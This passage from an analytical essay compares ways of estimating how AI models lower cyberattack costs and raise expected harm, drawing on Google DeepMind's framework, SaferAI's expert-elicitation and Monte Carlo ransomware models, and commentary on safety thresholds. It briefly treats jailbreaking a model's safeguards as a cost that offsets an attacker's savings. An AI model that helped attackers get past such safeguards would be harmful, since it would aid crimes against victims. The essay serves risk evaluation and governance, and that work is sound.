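At the end of October, Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon, again only to vetted defenders. It scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a vulnerability benchmark, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). The model is far more capable than the one in the 2025 paper, but its score is another solve rate and has the same weakness as the earlier ones.

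An attacker's real saving is what the model could save without safeguards, minus the cost of getting around them. If a jailbreak takes an expert a week, that work may cancel out the saving on a small attack but barely affect the saving on a large one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both the model's cyber capabilities and its safeguards' resistance to jailbreaks. Popa, one of the framework's lead authors, also co-wrote the company's public account of its precautions, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

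Other companies' models have also improved at the kind of test that Gemini 3 Pro failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The simulations differ from Google DeepMind's 13 challenges, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they make the 2025 score a risky guide to current models.

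Attackers' methods have also changed. In November 2025, Google's threat analysts described self-changing malware. This malware is better evidence than the two test tasks for the paper's suggestion that AI would help attackers evade detection.

Helping attackers work faster and at greater volume lowers their cost per victim, whether or not any single attack is new. The cost argument therefore gives no reason to contrast speed and volume with disruptive change, as the 2025 verdict did. The industrial-scale use that the analysts reported in May 2026 only appears to support that verdict because it is still a matter of speed and volume.

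## From cheaper attacks to expected harm

A developer who knows how much an AI model would save attackers still doesn't know what the attackers would do with the savings. Premise 4 is that cheaper attacks mean more attacks, or more harm. Rodriguez and colleagues want to know when a model will change attack costs "and potentially incidence", meaning the number of attacks, but they give no method for estimating the change in incidence from the change in costs.

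For one type of attack over a year, the calculation would be

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Cost affects expected harm indirectly, mostly through the first two terms of this formula, because cheaper attacks may attract new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. The AI that lowers the cost may also change the other two terms, for example by writing exploits that fail less often. A 50% cost saving could therefore accompany almost any change in harm.

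### How strongly attackers respond to cost

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each year at $10,000 each, and AI halves the cost. Economists measure the response to a change in price with a number called elasticity. If the elasticity is *e* at every price, halving the cost multiplies the number of attacks by 2 to the power of *e*.

| Elasticity | A possible reason | Attacks per year | Attackers' total spending |
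|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Attackers lack something other than money, such as accomplices they trust | 1,072 | $5.4 million |
| 1 | Attackers spend the same budget as before | 2,000 | $10 million |
| 2 | The lower cost brings in many newcomers | 4,000 | $20 million |

The last case has about forty times as many extra attacks as the first, but a test of the AI model would give the same result in both.

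Harm does not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of attacks. Criminals who attack only when it is profitable will already have gone after the most lucrative targets, so the attacks that become worthwhile when costs halve may do less damage on average than the earlier ones.

Phishing offers some evidence of how attackers respond to lower costs. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, written shortly before the Google DeepMind paper appeared, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note that phishing might have been expected to surge after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, since fluent emails now cost almost nothing. But the FBI's complaint centre found no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name programme run by Freenom.

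This evidence against premise 4 is weaker than it first appears. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. If so, making emails free to write hardly changed the cost of a phishing campaign, and attackers had little to respond to. The Freenom closure even supports the premise in reverse, since attacks fell after attackers lost a free input. But estimating an elasticity from it would require knowing how much the closure added to the cost of a campaign. The data also stop in 2024, before the industrial-scale use of AI that Google's threat analysts described in 2026.

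Lukošiūtė and Swanda treat cost as one of four reasons for attackers to adopt AI, along with reaching more victims at once, needing less expertise and getting past defences. They expect savings to matter to criminals who want money, while governments that spy may care more about scale. If they are right, the same model could have a high elasticity for fraud and a low one for espionage.

They also point out that researchers may be measuring the wrong cost saving. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes convincing emails would be of little use to these scammers.

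Defenders' use of AI is another unknown, because it could offset attackers' savings. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs $50,000 on average. If AI halves the cost of an attempt, but defenders use AI to find and fix flaws and the success rate falls to 10%, a success still costs $50,000. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring defences by the costs they impose on attackers who use AI. Measuring attack and defence in the same unit would be an advantage of the cost approach, but this is still only a suggestion.

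### A pilot study with seven experts

The main alternative is to estimate the harm itself. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried out part of the method in March 2025. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a criminal group that attacks one of America's largest listed companies. Their scenario has six steps:

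1. the number of groups that would try this
2. the number of attempts each would make in a year
3. the chance that their targeted phishing emails get them in
4. the chance that they develop and deploy working malware
5. the chance that they then achieve their objectives, such as stealing data or money
6. the damage from a successful attack

The pilot covered only the fourth step. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles from Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They then discussed and revised their answers, all within about 15 minutes per puzzle.

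The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, the range was 40% to 65%.

The experts worked in two groups, which ended up far apart on the hardest puzzle. The three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other group both gave 38%. The average of the five estimates is 58%, which none of them gave. With everything else unchanged, expected harm would be about 1.5 times as high under the lower group's estimate and about 2.9 times as high under the higher group's.

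They disagreed about what the puzzles show. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is messier than a puzzle and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles wouldn't resolve the disagreement, and recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies. Google DeepMind's cost approach needs such tests too, because someone has to translate its puzzle scores into savings for attackers.

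Some experts were also unsure whether "can solve" meant once or reliably. The difference matters a great deal for a benchmark like Google DeepMind's, which requires only one success in as many as 200 attempts.

### Nine models of expected harm

In December, SaferAI and outside cybersecurity experts published a much larger exercise, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range in sophistication from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's top cyber unit stealing weapons designs. The team left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so their average, like Google DeepMind's basket, probably overstates AI's effect on attacks in general.

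Their most detailed example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. In the baseline, without useful AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The chance of success is low because the attackers have to get through every step. They have a 60% chance of getting in and a 50% chance of then running their code, so their chance of getting through both steps is 30%. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of the damage. The expected ransom is $165,000, because about 30% of victims pay. Attackers therefore collect about a fifth of what victims lose, so an attack that is barely profitable can still do a lot of harm.

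To account for AI, the team needed estimates of how each number would change as models solved harder tasks. The tasks came from Cybench and BountyBench, a set based on real software flaws. Nine human experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, discuss one another's reasoning and then estimate again. For each number, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the human experts covered only ransomware against smaller companies.

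For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. One human expert checked all of the model's figures for implausible values.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the uncertainty through to the result. A program picks one expert, draws a random value for each term from that expert's range and multiplies them. After 100,000 repetitions, the result is a spread of possible harms. These are the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario, with the 5th to 95th percentile in each cell and the most likely value in brackets:

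| | With the AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves even the hardest benchmark tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 to 58 (12) | 5 to 64 (18) |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 to 588 (215) | 72 to 712 (250) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28m to $1.8m ($0.70m) | $0.38m to $1.5m ($0.76m) |
| Total harm per year | $9m to $1.7bn ($103m) | $30m to $2.9bn ($196m) |

In the first column, the top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. The range for each factor is much narrower, but multiplying the factors compounds their uncertainty. The two ranges for total harm also overlap almost completely, so even a large improvement in AI would be hard to see in a single year's losses.

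### What the models found

Murray and colleagues found that the AI available in October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in the amateur invoice fraud scenario, which starts with phishing. The simulated experts' reasons included AI's skill at writing personalised emails, though savings of this kind seem to have had little effect on phishing in 2023. Swanda co-authored both papers, but the later one doesn't reconcile the experts' reasoning with the 2023 evidence.

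Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from Claude's overconfident estimates, which had narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some of the very high values that pull up an average.

In the scenario that both humans and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total harm than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities. Premise 4 depends on two of these quantities, the number of attackers and the number of attempts.

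Some of the human experts doubted that technical skill is what keeps people out of ransomware. Affiliates, who carry out attacks with a larger gang's software, need that gang's trust, and one such gang, LockBit, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts wondered whether existing groups would want to attack more often, since each attack could get them caught. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for a change in harm in any of the nine scenarios.

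This is opinion, much of it from a language model, but it suggests that established criminals may respond only weakly to lower costs. The total number of attacks rose most in the amateur fraud scenario and in one where small groups steal data using bought passwords. Premise 4 is more plausible in these scenarios because beginners need fewer contacts and less equipment to start.

The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its models assume that attackers have full access to the AI without safeguards, and they leave out any new response by defenders. The researchers justify the second omission by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster, but the estimates of harm will be too high if defenders catch up.

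### Choosing between cost and harm

The best argument for the cost approach is that it needs fewer guesses. To calculate expected harm, a developer must estimate how criminals will behave and how much victims will lose, and could easily reach a reassuring total by choosing a low number of attackers.

Cost estimates are also easier to prove wrong. Researchers can check them against uplift studies, which measure how much time a model saves, and against criminal markets, where the price of custom malware should fall if AI has made it much cheaper to write.

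A harm model is harder to test because its range is so wide. Murray and colleagues did check that their ransomware baseline, scaled up to all affiliates, implies ransom payments of about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis reported for 2024. But losses vary widely for reasons unrelated to AI. In a survey by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A similar change due to AI would be hard to detect. Researchers would do better to test individual terms, such as the chance of developing working malware.

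Still, a decision about releasing a model depends on harm. A 50% cut in the cost of an attack that does $1 million of damage a year matters much less than a 10% cut for one that does $10 billion. Decision-makers also have to weigh the harm against the model's benefits to defenders, and they can't compare those benefits with a percentage saving for attackers. The harm models also show how uncertain their estimates are, which Google DeepMind's published averages don't.

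A guaranteed loss of $100 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but a government would probably worry more about the second. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount, and that their method doesn't capture extreme events well.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by using measured savings to help estimate the numbers of attackers and attempts. They would also need to know the elasticity, or how much those numbers rise as attacks become cheaper, which neither group has measured.

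### Outside reception

Outside commentators have written more about the framework's uses and Google DeepMind's safety rules than about the cost argument. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Framework to Exploit AI's Cyber Weaknesses* is a favourable summary that quotes only the company's report. It presents the challenges that Gemini 2.0 Flash failed as good places for defenders to break an attack, because attackers probably had no help from AI there. That advice goes out of date quickly, since Gemini 3 Pro could solve nearly all of the hard challenges by November 2025.

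Murray and colleagues started from Google DeepMind's seven attack types but found that they don't describe whole attacks, since phishing, for example, is only one step. They also suggested that future work could use privileged data like Google's. Both comments are practical, and neither is an objection to using falling costs as a warning sign.

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends testing whether models help with known bottlenecks. It describes the critical point as a meaningful reduction in the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need. This is close to Google DeepMind's idea of cost, but the forum gives no number and acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves how much help counts as "significant".

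The forum also says its members mostly set thresholds for capabilities rather than risk because future risks are too uncertain to estimate reliably, although risk thresholds are more direct. The forum lists Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, even though its wording refers to expected harm. This label seems to fit the company's practice, since its main published evidence is a count of solved challenges.

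The sharpest criticism, about who makes the decision, comes from *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post written in a personal capacity by a member of GovAI, which researches AI governance. The author welcomes several changes in the April 2026 version but objects that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google DeepMind says it may involve outside parties "as needed", but it doesn't specify when, what information they would get, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The author suggests that the company publish reports on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic has committed to do. For cyberattacks, such a report could include the company's unpublished estimates of how much of each attack phase AI could automate, so that outsiders could check them.
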